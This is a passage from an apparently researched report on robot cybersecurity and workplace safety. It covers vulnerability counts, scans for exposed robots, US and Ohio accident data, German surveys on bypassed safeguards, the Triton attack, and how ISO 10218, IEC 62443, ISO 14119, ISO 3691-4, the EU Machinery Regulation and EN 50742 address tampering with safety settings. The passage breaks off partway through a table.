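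- An attacker could exploit 167 of these flaws (65%) over a network, without logging in and without any action by the user.
- The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (50%), compared with 90% for flaws in AI software.
- It judged that 81 (32%) could have serious physical effects. It stresses that this is its own analysis and does not refer to proven attacks.

These figures do not show how many flaws are both easy to exploit and physically dangerous. The 81 dangerous flaws could all be among the 167 that need no login or user action, or all among the other 88.

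A flaw with no confirmed fix may already be closed. On 1 September, Unitree released new firmware for its G1 humanoid that reportedly blocks Laflamme's Bluetooth attack, but he has not checked it. Even a published fix protects only the robots whose owners install it.

The database contains only flaws that someone has found and made public. A robot model with no entries may be secure, or nobody may have tested it. Each flaw counts once, whether it affects a few research robots or thousands of factory cobots. The database also excludes misuse of legitimate access, because a technician who knows the safety password can raise a speed limit without exploiting a flaw.

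Typical flaw records also make it hard to judge how badly someone could get hurt. The usual severity scale, CVSS, was made for computer systems in general. IOActive (2026) describes helping to develop an alternative for robots, RVSS, because CVSS misses the effect on safety and the robot's surroundings. For example, Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, warned that an attacker on the local network could lock out the operator of a Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, and prevent them from taking back control. INCIBE knew of no fix for this flaw, which is much more dangerous in a crowded building than on an empty test site.

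### A flaw in the equipment around the robot

A robot database can also miss flaws in the machines that work with the robot. In many factories, a PLC coordinates the robot with conveyors, doors and other machines. Many manufacturers build the CODESYS Control software into their PLCs, so one flaw in it can affect equipment from several companies.

The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026) reported on 3 December that an attacker who can reach an affected controller's programming interface can run code on the controller without a password. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10 and affects 26 products. Fixes were available for 13 of them, and CODESYS planned to release the rest during December.

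CODESYS Safety SIL2, which is software for running safety functions, was one of the 13 affected products with a fix. Nobody has demonstrated that the flaw can defeat a certified safety function in use, but researchers at the security firm Limes Security ran their own code on a physical Schneider Electric controller in a laboratory. CISA knew of no real attacks when it assessed the flaw that week. CODESYS says that well over 10 million compatible controllers are in use, but this figure includes controllers without the flaw.

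Public records of software flaws can lag far behind what researchers know. Limes Security found about 40 flaws in CODESYS products and reported them in July. By early December, only 11 had entries in the public catalogue of flaws, while about 30 remained confidential so that the vendor could fix them first.

### Scans for exposed machines

Researchers use internet scans to estimate how many machines outsiders can reach. The scanning program contacts many public addresses and records which kinds of device answer. In 2017, Maggi and colleagues reported tens of thousands of industrial devices on public addresses and said that these could include robots. They identified 28 robots, and that count is a better guide to how many were exposed at the time.

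Some owners do not know that their robots are online. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) looked for research robots that used ROS, the predecessor of ROS 2. The researchers found two of their own machines, a Baxter robot and a drone, which they had never meant to make public and which could have injured someone. They also took control of one of the robots in the scan, with its owner's consent, and confirmed that a stranger could reach the motors through an open connection.

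These scans are too old to show how many robots are exposed today. They cover public addresses, so they would also normally miss robots that an intruder can reach only indirectly, for example through an infected laptop or the manufacturer's cloud service. In 2026, a researcher took a digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum and used it to control a second one through the cloud. The manufacturer has since fixed the problem.

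### Deaths and injuries

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths in a government census of fatal work injuries. The census draws on death certificates, official investigations, news reports and other sources. Layne searched the census's short descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

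Most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. The robot was stationary in 34 cases and mobile in seven, and in 32 cases it came into contact with the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The descriptions specify the work for 17 of them, 12 of whom were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

The share of deaths that occurred during maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. Layne warns that this may partly reflect better record-keeping, because the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011.

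Layne did not code for bypassed guards or wrong settings, so we can't tell from these figures how many deaths involved either. Ten descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or safety curtain, but that doesn't establish whether the protection was working. In one warehouse accident that Layne cites, a laser-guided forklift started moving again and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. Layne attributes this and similar accidents to a failure to properly switch off the robot and lock it out, which means securing the power switch so that no one can turn it back on. That is plausible, but a scanner zone that was too short could also have contributed to the forklift accident.

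The number of deaths depends heavily on the definition of a robot. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reported that NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne, who also worked at NIOSH, counted 41 over a period two years longer, probably because of stricter criteria. Layne still considers this an undercount, partly because the search left out terms such as "manipulator" and "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot). Investigators in Washington State also have to search by keyword, and according to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, a standard classification would help.

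Injuries are far more common than deaths. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims, or about 54 a year. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work. Six claims involved permanent total disability, and one involved a death.

Many of these injuries had little to do with a robot's safety settings. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and in 202 cases the robot had no power. Suresh and colleagues classified 76% of the claims as collaborative, but they used this label for applications such as assembly, material handling and welding, and their data begin in 2001, before cobots were common. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the danger of working beside a cobot.

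The Ohio records describe each injury in one to three sentences. For 55% of the claims, reviewers could not determine whether the robot was in a cage. In one case, a worker reached under a driverless vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand. The reviewers classified the vehicle as mobile, powered and uncaged, but had no category for whether a safety function had failed.

| Record | Cases | During maintenance | Guard bypassed | Wrong safety setting |
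|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne, US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | At least 24 | Not coded | Not coded |
| Suresh and colleagues, Ohio claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |

Annual claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate an injury rate because they lacked reliable employee numbers. The data also exclude most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves.

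The federal dataset of severe injuries is newer but much smaller. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examined reports to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. According to Suresh and colleagues, the study included 77 robot-related incidents from 2015 to 2022. The study concluded that workplaces need guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs, and that measures after contact should focus on finger amputations. It also called for more detailed and structured accident reports.

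### How often people bypass safeguards

German accident statistics did not record whether someone had tampered with a machine, so the country's accident insurers surveyed people who worked with machines or inspected them. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) used two questionnaires in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*. The first, sent out in 2004, drew replies from 940 people connected with metalworking companies, about two thirds of them inspectors or workplace safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that almost 37% of protective devices on machines were bypassed permanently or at times.

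This figure is an average of opinions, because a full count would have meant inspecting about 133,000 metalworking companies, which the insurers considered impractical. The companies' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

A DGUV press release applied the 37% figure to machines instead of protective devices, which changes its meaning. If every machine had three devices, each with an independent 37% chance of being bypassed, about 75% of machines would have at least one bypassed device. Tampering probably clusters on certain machines, so the real share would be lower.

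For the second questionnaire, inspectors documented 202 cases that they found or staff pointed out during visits. Most involved switches on movable guards, often on presses, lathes and milling machines. People had removed or bridged the switches, or had defeated them by inserting a spare actuator, the part that signals to the switch that the guard is closed. The tampering took 12 minutes on average. Apfeld and colleagues acknowledge that such visible changes may be over-represented compared with tampering in software. An inspector can see a bridged switch while walking past, but would have to open the settings to notice a changed speed limit.

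The inspectors also asked operators what they gained from the bypass:

- About a quarter mentioned faster work or higher output.
- Others wanted a better view of the work, which the guard blocked.
- About 8% could clear faults more efficiently, and 7% could set up the machine faster.
- In more than 9% of cases, the work required the bypass.

Roughly 30 to 40% of the machines that people had tampered with for automatic operation or setup offered no safe way to do the job, so poor design was part of the problem. A stricter password would not have solved that problem, because the operators would still have needed to do the work.

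Operators also rated the danger from the bypass lower than inspectors did, at an average of 2.5 compared with 4.2 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Apfeld and colleagues explain that people come to regard a risky action as harmless when they repeat it without an accident. This could also explain why over two thirds of the bypasses made for a particular task stayed in place after the machine returned to automatic operation.

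Managers and suppliers were often involved in bypassing safeguards. Companies tolerated the bypass in almost 60% of cases, and 14% of operators said their employer expected it. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service or installation staff had shown how to defeat the safeguard. In 10 cases, the machine came with the means to do so, such as a key or a code. Sharing a code would be especially risky on a cobot, where one safety password may give access to every limit.

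### The later German survey

DGUV's research institute conducted a new survey from 2020 to 2022, this time in all industries. *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* (DGUV, 2024) reports the answers of 839 people, most of them safety specialists. Respondents estimated that people tampered with safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10.0%.

| Question | 2006 report | 2020–2022 survey |
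|---|---|---|
| How common is tampering? | Almost 37% of protective devices | 27.2% of machines |
| Do managers know about it? | Companies tolerated it in almost 60% of the inspected cases | 50.8% of respondents knew of a case that a supervisor had been aware of |
| Do manufacturers contribute? | Staff showed how to do it in 19 of 202 cases | 21.3% of respondents said that manufacturers' staff had bypassed safeguards at their sites |

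The two headline figures do not prove that tampering became less common, because one covers devices in metalworking and the other covers machines in all industries. More direct evidence comes from the later respondents, 57% of whom thought there was less tampering than ten years before, while 19% thought there was more. But the institute recruited them through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media, so people especially interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

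Respondents most often named fault-finding (63%), setup (52%) and repair (51%) as the tasks for which people bypass safeguards. The maintenance deaths Layne reports involved similar tasks. The overlap is worrying, but it doesn't show that bypassed safeguards caused those deaths, since a person can also enter a robot cell through a gate that works properly.

Respondents reported more tampering and more accidents where managers tolerated tampering. Where a supervisor had known of a case, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were tampered with, compared with 23% elsewhere, and 37% reported an accident caused by tampering, compared with 18%. Managers may well influence both tampering and accidents, but respondents who knew their company better may also have been aware of more bypasses, accidents and tolerant supervisors.

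EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) linked the survey to an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from tampering with safeguards. That number does not appear in DGUV's published results, which show only that 26% of respondents knew of at least one such accident at a company they worked for or advised. A national total cannot be calculated from that percentage alone.

Neither survey gives separate figures for robots. Cobots and mobile robots often rely on scanners rather than movable guards, and people seem to bypass scanners less. In the later survey, 15% of respondents said that people often or constantly bypassed devices such as light barriers, compared with 45% for movable guards. However, colleagues might never notice that someone had shortened a scanner zone in software, so they could not report it.

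### Triton and attacks meant to cause harm

The clearest real case of malware aimed at safety equipment occurred in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Intruders gained access to a computer used to program the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, and tried to reprogram them with malware known as Triton. A key switch could have blocked the changes, but someone had left it in the programming position.

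The attack came to light when the controllers' redundant processors failed a comparison of their code, which happened only because the intruders had made a mistake. Some controllers then shut the plant down safely, and investigators found the malware. The security firm FireEye disclosed the attack in December 2017.

Triton proves that attackers have tried to alter safety controllers in a working plant, but a robot cell differs in several ways:

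- The Saudi controllers protected a chemical process. Disabling them would cause a disaster only if the process also became dangerous, through a fault or a second attack. A mobile robot with a disabled scanner could hit the next person who walks in front of it.
- A failure at a chemical plant could harm many people at once. A robot usually endangers only the few people within its reach, so it is a less attractive target for large-scale sabotage.
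- Intruders had to study a specialised plant. Someone who learns to change the limits of a popular cobot might be able to use the same method in many factories.

A fixed robot arm is usually easier to make safe than a chemical plant, because cutting the power stops it within a fraction of a second. That advantage disappears if an intruder has altered the function that triggers the stop.

### Injuries from malicious changes to a robot

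Neither Layne's study of deaths up to 2017 nor the Ohio study of claims up to 2020 reports an injury from a malicious change to a robot's safety parameters. Neither study looked for such injuries, so this is weak evidence that none has happened. To find one, an investigator would need to suspect tampering, save the settings before anyone changed them and know the correct values. The cobots that Steger and colleagues tested kept few or no records of outside commands, and IOActive's 2017 demonstration showed that a forged configuration could display the original checksum. An intruder might also restore the correct values after the accident.

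If three such injuries had occurred and investigators had a 20% chance of recognising each one, there would be a 51% chance (0.8³) that they recognised none and the record was empty.

The accident data also come from years when most industrial robots worked behind fences and AI could not yet help much with breaking into networks, so the data are a poor guide to the risk of working beside newer robots.

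The records make it unlikely that malicious changes have caused many deaths. Even if attackers had caused all 41 deaths in Layne's study, that would be fewer than two a year in the United States, though the count is incomplete. The descriptions of the deaths also suggest ordinary causes, such as working on a robot without locking out its power.

Better accident reports could provide stronger evidence. Suresh and colleagues recommend recording the robot's model number. To find altered safety parameters, investigators would also need to copy the robot's safety configuration immediately after an injury and compare each value with the one the integrator approved.

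## Technical standards for factories and warehouses

After an injury, investigators can check a robot's settings against approved values only if someone approved and recorded those values. Technical standards describe much of this approval and recording, and specify how reliable the safety functions must be. The main robot standard, ISO 10218, first included cybersecurity requirements in its 2025 edition, and that edition leaves many decisions to whoever assesses the threats to a particular robot or installation.

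### How the standards fit together

Machine safety standards come in three types. Type A applies to all machines, type B to one aspect of safety or one kind of protective device, and type C to one kind of machine. If their requirements differ, type C takes precedence, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025). A robot cell may also contain a press or conveyor with its own type-C standard. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2021), also shows ISO 11161, a standard for the combined manufacturing system. Security standards from the IEC, the international body for electrical standards, are not part of this classification.

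| Standard | Subject | Deliberate changes it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 (type A) | Risk assessment and risk reduction for any machine | Predictable misuse, such as removing a guard to save time |
| ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 (type B) | Reliability of safety functions | Unauthorised use of the tools for entering safety parameters |
| ISO 14119 (type B) | Interlocks on guards | Defeating an interlock |
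| ISO 10218-1 (type C) | The industrial robot | Unauthorised access to the robot |
| ISO 10218-2 (type C) | The robot's installation | Unauthorised access to the installation |
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems | Intrusion and misuse of access |
| IEC TS 63074 | Security of safety-related controls | Attacks that could disable or weaken a safety function |

Under ISO 12100, the assessor estimates how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is and whether people could avoid it. The designer then reduces the risk, first by changing the machine, then by adding safeguards, and finally by providing warnings and instructions. The assessment includes misuse that follows from predictable human behaviour. That description fits a technician who shortens a scanner zone to avoid stops, but not an intruder who does it to hurt someone.

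ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, and IEC 62061 grades them by safety integrity level (SIL). Performance level d corresponds to SIL 2. ISO 13849-1 also requires the software for entering safety parameters to prevent unauthorised changes, for example with a password.

### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

Part 1 is for robot manufacturers. Part 2 covers the installation, which includes the tool, the workpieces and the robot's program. Roberta Nelson Shea stresses in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that Part 2 applies to whoever does the integration, including a factory that buys an arm and sets it up itself. Nelson Shea works for Universal Robots and led the ISO group that revised the standard.

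The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, and the new one requires more than 20, according to Nelson Shea. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists additions such as limits on stopping time and distance, and an interlock that prevents an unexpected restart. Some functions are mandatory only if the robot has a particular feature.

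Part 2 has an annex that gives each safety function a default level. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives these examples:

| Safety function | Required result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All dangerous functions stop | c, or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | The dangerous functions assigned to the protective device stop | d, or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop | d, or SIL 2 |
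| Reduced speed | The robot stays at or below a set speed of no more than 250 mm/s | d, or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop has the lowest default of the four, probably because it backs up the other protections and depends on someone pressing a button. ISO lists the annex as normative, so an installation must follow it to comply, although IBF Solutions calls it informative. An integrator can depart from the defaults by carrying out a more detailed risk assessment, using any method it chooses. *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, an article by KAN, the German commission for workplace safety and standards, explains that the final draft requires this assessment to use the risk factors and thresholds in the annex.

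The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required level d and a design in which a single fault could not disable the safety function. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two safety specialists at an automation company, describes a draft that would also accept SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 258 years. The specialists wondered whether this would lead to robots with a single safety channel. Such a robot would have no second channel that might stop it if an intruder tampered with the first.

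The new edition also divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a manipulator mass of up to 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 N and a maximum speed of 250 mm/s. A robot that exceeds any of these limits belongs to Class II. Hartmann and colleagues give the required levels as b for Class I and d for Class II. Level b allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, ten times the maximum for level d.

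The lower requirement, level b, makes sense for a robot whose motors and gears cannot exceed the Class I limits. If a stronger robot stayed below 250 mm/s only because of a stored value, level b would no longer be justified once someone raised that value.

Most of the collaborative robot rules in ISO/TS 15066 are now in ISO 10218-2. The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because an arm that is safe with a foam pad may be dangerous with a blade. It describes three methods for collaborative work: hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The annex on separation distance is normative, but the annex with the contact limits is informative.

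The United States has adopted ISO 10218 as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. The previous edition was also the basis for the American R15.06 and Canadian Z434 standards, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

### Unauthorised changes to safety settings

Part 2 of ISO 10218 is three times as long as its predecessor, according to IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026). Its cybersecurity clause, 5.2.16, is less than a page long. Other clauses cover the entry of safety parameters, the checking of their values and the instructions for remote interventions.

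The matching clause in Part 1 requires the manufacturer to assess cyber threats. According to Hartmann and colleagues, if the assessment finds that a threat could create a security risk, the manufacturer must secure the robot's communication interfaces, check users' identities and encrypt communication. The handbook must explain the functions that prevent unauthorised access and tell users that they also need to take organisational measures.

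A robot's protection against tampering depends on the assessment. An assessor may decide that a robot without a network connection needs no encryption. If the factory connects it for remote maintenance two years later, that decision is out of date, but the robot still has only the protection chosen for offline use.

Hartmann and colleagues mention checksums and identifiers as ways to verify the configuration of safety parameters. An intruder can forge a checksum, so a manufacturer would also need a digital signature or similar protection, and might add one only if its threat assessment covered forgery.

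The rules on communication use three categories of network from IEC 62280, the third of which covers networks where designers cannot rule out unauthorised access. The standard also defines a "masked message", which Hartmann and colleagues connect with spoofing (sending false messages that appear genuine). The common safety fieldbus protocols need additional cryptographic protection against spoofing.

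KAN describes two more rules in the final draft that limit what an intruder can do. The first allows only one control station, including any remote station, to be active at a time. The second treats activating an operating mode as a safety function, but not selecting one. This matters for arms such as ABB's YuMi, which has no physical mode switch, because the safety requirements would apply when the new mode takes effect, regardless of what someone selected on the screen.

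### Defeating interlocks

ISO 14119 has the most practical rules on tampering by people who work at the machine. A designer must first find out whether anyone has a reason to defeat an interlock, then remove that reason if possible. For instance, if a technician can find a fault only by watching the robot move, the designer can provide a reduced-speed mode for use with the gate open. Many of the bypassed machines in the survey by Apfeld and colleagues lacked such a safe option.

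If there is still a reason to defeat the interlock, the designer has to make it harder to defeat. The designer can put the switch out of reach or behind a cover, and fasten the actuator with rivets or one-way screws. The control system can also check for implausible signals, such as one showing that a gate stayed closed for a whole shift when workers have to open it every hour.

Another measure is to give each actuator a code that its switch recognises. ISO 14119 rates coding as low if there are up to 9 possible codes, medium if there are 10 to 1,000, and high if there are more than 1,000. With high coding, a spare actuator from another machine is very unlikely to work. A worker could still defeat the interlock with the original actuator if it can be removed from the gate.

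The rules in ISO 14119 apply to interlocks on guards, so they do not cover a cobot that has no fence. A technician who shortens the cobot's scanner zone has the same motive as someone who bridges a gate switch. Designers could apply the standard's approach to stored settings by asking why anyone would want to change them, but the standard does not require this.

### Security levels

IEC 62443 defines four security levels by the kind of attacker a system should withstand. The examples in the table concern a cobot's speed limit.

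| Level | Attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | An operator opens the safety menu by mistake and changes the limit |
| 2 | Deliberate, with simple means, few resources and general skills | A former employee tries the default password |
| 3 | Deliberate, with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial controls | An intruder forges a configuration with a matching checksum |
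| 4 | As level 3, but with extensive resources and strong motivation | A well-funded team studies the safety controller for months, then attacks it |

The factory divides its system into zones and sets a target level of protection for each. A product's capability level is the protection it can provide when properly configured. The level an installation achieves may be lower, for example because the integrator left a default account active.

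According to KAN, the final draft of ISO 10218-1 generally treated level 2 as adequate for parts of the control system that can affect safety, including those that change safety settings, and level 1 as adequate for everything else. Universal Robots plans level 1 for PolyScope X, which would be too low for any part of the software that can change safety settings, unless the safety controller protects those settings separately.

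Level 2 is also a modest standard given the published laboratory attacks, several of which required detailed knowledge of robot controllers. The levels are based on the assumption that such knowledge is scarce. AISI's tests of AI models suggest that this assumption is becoming less reliable, although its hardest test did not involve robots.

IEC TS 63074, a technical specification from 2023, applies IEC 62443 to machine safety controls. The designer looks for weaknesses that an attacker could use to stop a safety function from protecting people, then chooses countermeasures that do not impair that function. For a cobot, the designer might list the speed limit, the safety planes, the tool data and the laptop used to change them. The specification does not assign a performance level to resistance to attack.

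### A remotely maintained cobot cell

Suppose a cobot fastens gearbox covers beside a worker, with no fence between them. Its stored speed limit is 0.2 m/s, and a maintenance company in another city connects to it over the internet. ISO 10218-2 and IEC 62443 both apply, but to different parts of the job.

The integrator assesses the risks under ISO 10218-2 before the first connection. According to Hartmann and colleagues, this assessment covers 22 kinds of task, including changes to the application and its software, while the old edition covered ten. The integrator also checks the stored safety parameters and provides the factory with instructions for remote interventions.

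Under IEC 62443, the factory puts the cobot and its safety controller in a separate zone and controls the connection to it. If the target is security level 2, every technician needs a personal account, someone has to approve each request for remote access, and the system must be able to end the session. Only level 3 and above require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, for logins from an untrusted network. At level 2, an intruder with a stolen password might therefore get in if the person at the factory approved the request without calling the technician to confirm it.

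Suppose a technician raises a robot's speed limit to 0.5 m/s because the cell is behind schedule. The right person has logged in, the factory has approved the connection and the log records the change, so the access controls have worked as IEC 62443 intends. But the higher speed may be dangerous. In the contact model, a 15 kg robot moving at 0.5 m/s exerts 261 N on the chest of someone who is free to recoil, which is within the 280 N limit. If the worker's back is against a bench, the force is 306 N, more than twice the 140 N limit for a trapped person.

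ISO 10218-2 requires whoever changes the application to assess and validate it again. A remote technician cannot measure contact forces, so someone at the factory has to measure them before the worker returns.

IEC 62443 requires a second person to approve critical actions only at security level 4. A factory can adopt that rule at any level, and doing so would be sensible for changes to safety parameters. One person could confirm the technician's identity, and the other could check that the new limit is safe. The factory should then save the approved configuration outside the robot, so that it has a reliable copy to compare with the robot's settings later.

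### Driverless trucks and mobile robots

ISO 3691-4 is the type-C standard for driverless industrial trucks, which include most mobile robots that carry goods. It covers brakes, speed, stability and the detection of people, and some of its requirements depend on the layout of the building. Where there is too little clearance beside the route for a person to escape, the operator has to mark the area as a hazard zone, and the truck needs additional precautions there.

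The truck's map may therefore contain safety parameters. If someone relabels a hazard zone as an ordinary aisle, the truck may drive at full speed through a gap where it can crush a person against a shelf. Its scanner zones and their checksums would be unchanged.

The standard's detection tests use cylinders that represent a person's leg and a person lying down. These tests can show that the scanner works, but because the cylinders are stationary, they do not reveal a zone that is long enough to protect a stationary person but too short for someone walking towards the truck.

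The 2023 edition of ISO 3691-4 has no cybersecurity clause like the one in ISO 10218-2. Its requirements for reliable controls help against faults, but a warehouse operator who wants protection against tampering has to apply IEC 62443 as well.

The American standard ANSI/A3 R15.08 covers three types of industrial mobile robot. Type A is the vehicle alone, type B adds an attachment such as a conveyor, and type C adds a robot arm. Part 1 (2020) is for manufacturers and Part 2 (2023) is for integrators. Both parts predate the cybersecurity clauses in ISO 10218:2025, so they could not incorporate them.

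Type C fills a gap between the ISO standards. ISO 10218 covers an arm mounted on a vehicle but excludes hazards from the vehicle's movement, while ISO 3691-4 mainly covers the vehicle. Someone could create a hazard by changing how the arm and vehicle work together, for example by letting the arm reach past the scanner zone while the vehicle is moving.

### Robots that must balance

ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that must actively control their balance, such as two-legged humanoids. It is still a committee draft, and national standards bodies must comment and vote before it is published, which can take years. For example, ISO sent Part 2 of ISO 10218 to its members for a vote in December 2020 and published it in February 2025, although KAN had hoped for 2023.

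A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, unlike a bolted-down arm or a four-wheeled vehicle. If its motors lose power and the joints go limp, its centre of mass can drop 0.8 m in as little as 0.4 seconds, which would leave a person beside it hardly any time to react.

Brakes that lock every joint would stop a legged robot from collapsing, but it could still topple over with its joints rigid. A robot 1.7 m tall could hit someone up to 1.7 m from its feet. A safer stop keeps the motors running until the robot has sat or knelt down, then cuts the power.

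If the robot needs two seconds to sit down, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time. Adding 1.7 m in case the robot falls while sitting down gives a separation of 4.9 m, more than four times the distance in the earlier example of an arm that stops in 0.4 seconds.

The balance controller is part of the safety function, so its computer, software and settings need the same protection as a speed limit. An intruder who altered only the balance settings could make the robot fall during a correctly triggered protective stop.

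### Where the standards stop

Older robots are the largest gap by number. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) states that Part 1 does not apply to robots made before its publication. Almost 3.5 million industrial robots were in use in early 2024, according to KEBA, and industrial equipment can last 20 years. Many robots designed under an edition without cybersecurity requirements could therefore still be working in the 2040s. In Europe, conflicting national standards can remain in force until March 2027, which adds to the number of such robots.

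The standards' rules on changes after installation are weaker in practice than in the text. A factory that fits a new tool takes on the integrator's duties under Part 2, but the technician who makes the change may not know that. Someone who secretly raises a safety limit will not start a new risk assessment. The standards would cover such changes better if they required the robot to compare its settings with a protected copy of the approved values before each start.

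Learned behaviour models cause a more basic problem, because Part 2 requires an assessment of the whole application, including the workpieces and the program. If a model determines what the robot picks up and how it moves, the integrator has no fixed program to assess and may not know every object the robot will handle.

A learned model that is part of a safety function, such as detecting people, also has to reach the required performance level. The failure rates behind those levels come mainly from hardware, and no comparable rate exists for a detector that fails to recognise a person in unusual clothing. KAN notes that the final drafts did not support self-developing AI in safety functions. That exclusion would not cover a detector that stays the same after installation, so it would not settle whether the detector is accurate enough or how to protect its weights. EN 50742, the European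 draft on protection against corruption, could help protect the weights but would not help with accuracy.

ISO 10218 does not cover service robots that the public can access. It was written on the assumption that everyone near the robot is a working adult. It covers an arm that assembles pumps in a factory but not the same arm making coffee in a station, where the people nearby may include children and nobody has trained them to recognise a fault. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, so a manufacturer that moves an arm from industry to public service cannot simply reuse its ISO 10218 assessment. It has to reconsider the force limits, how staff would notice that someone had changed them, and who can reach the controls.

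## What European and American law requires

Technical standards are binding only when a law or contract requires them. The European Union is about to make protection against tampering a legal condition for selling a new machine. The United States has no such condition and relies mainly on employers' duty to keep workplaces safe.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 to machines newly placed on the market. It replaces a 2006 directive that had no specific rule against deliberate interference with software. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, which for a cobot cell is usually the integrator, the company that adds the tool, program and safeguards. A bare robot arm normally counts as "partly completed machinery", so the integrator has to assess the finished cell and declare that it complies.

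### The Machinery Regulation's rules on tampering

The safety requirements are in Annex III. Under point 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", connecting another device to a machine, even remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must also identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and ensure they are "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption". A cobot's stored speed limit falls under this rule if the risk assessment relies on it.

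Point 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could endanger people. Researchers have published attacks on robot controllers since 2017, so a manufacturer could hardly argue that a forged configuration was unforeseeable.

Under the same point, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the control system must prevent operators from changing settings in ways that could be dangerous. The regulation counts people who adjust, maintain or repair a machine as operators, so a password that technicians know is not enough. For a 15 kg robot that could press someone against a bench, the contact model permits speeds up to 0.23 m/s. The integrator could let technicians choose any speed up to that limit and require a new assessment for anything faster.

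The regulation also requires records:

- **Software identification:** the machine must be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely.
- **Evidence of interventions:** the machine must collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate changes to its software or configuration. This includes a new speed limit from an authorised technician.
- **Tracing log:** a log of interventions and safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload.
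- **Decision data:** if a safety system has "self-evolving behaviour", the regulation's term for certain learning systems, data on its safety decisions must remain available for one year.

The tracing log and decision data serve only to prove compliance when a national authority requests them and gives its reasons. The rule does not give an injured worker the right to see them.

Under point 1.2.6, a failure of the power supply or network must not cause an uncontrolled change to the machine's parameters if that could be dangerous. Suppose the connection drops while an integrator is loading new settings, and the cobot has received a new, higher speed limit but still has the old safety planes. The higher speed may be safe only with the new planes. The controller can avoid this by using the old configuration until the whole new one has arrived and passed its checks.

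Under point 1.4.1, guards and protective devices must not be easy to bypass. They must also block the view as little as possible and, where possible, allow maintenance without anyone removing or disabling them. These requirements address several of the reasons operators gave for bypassing safeguards in the survey by Apfeld and colleagues. Point 1.4.3 requires that protective devices be adjustable only by an intentional action. This helps prevent accidental changes to a scanner zone, but it doesn't prevent a technician from deliberately shortening the zone to avoid stops.

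A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A kitchen robot that cuts a hand instead of an apple would break this rule even if its arm stayed within its permitted area. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before sale. The European Commission's guide to the regulation will cover AI but will not be binding, according to *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

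### The method of EN 50742

The regulation does not specify what counts as adequate protection. EN 50742, the European standard on protection against corruption, is supposed to do so. CENELEC's draft of December 2025 offers manufacturers two routes, both of which start from an ordinary risk assessment under ISO 12100. Approach A is self-contained:

1. The designer identifies the software, data and hardware that affect safety.
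2. The designer lists every connection through which someone could alter them, and describes the protection that the surroundings provide, such as a locked room. Unnecessary connections have to go.
3. For each safety function, the designer rates the attack potential. This depends on how exposed the function is, how much opportunity an attacker has and how capable the attacker is.
4. The designer assigns a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3.
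5. The designer adds the protections for that level and checks that they do not impair the safety function, for example by delaying a stop.
6. The instructions tell the user about any remaining weaknesses and how to compensate for them.

Although the draft treats the probability of an attack as unpredictable, the rating does include the likelihood that an attack would succeed, which the designer can judge from the machine and its surroundings. The level also depends on whether the possible injury is reversible:

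| Attack potential | Lowest level, irreversible injury | Lowest level, reversible injury |
|---|---|---|
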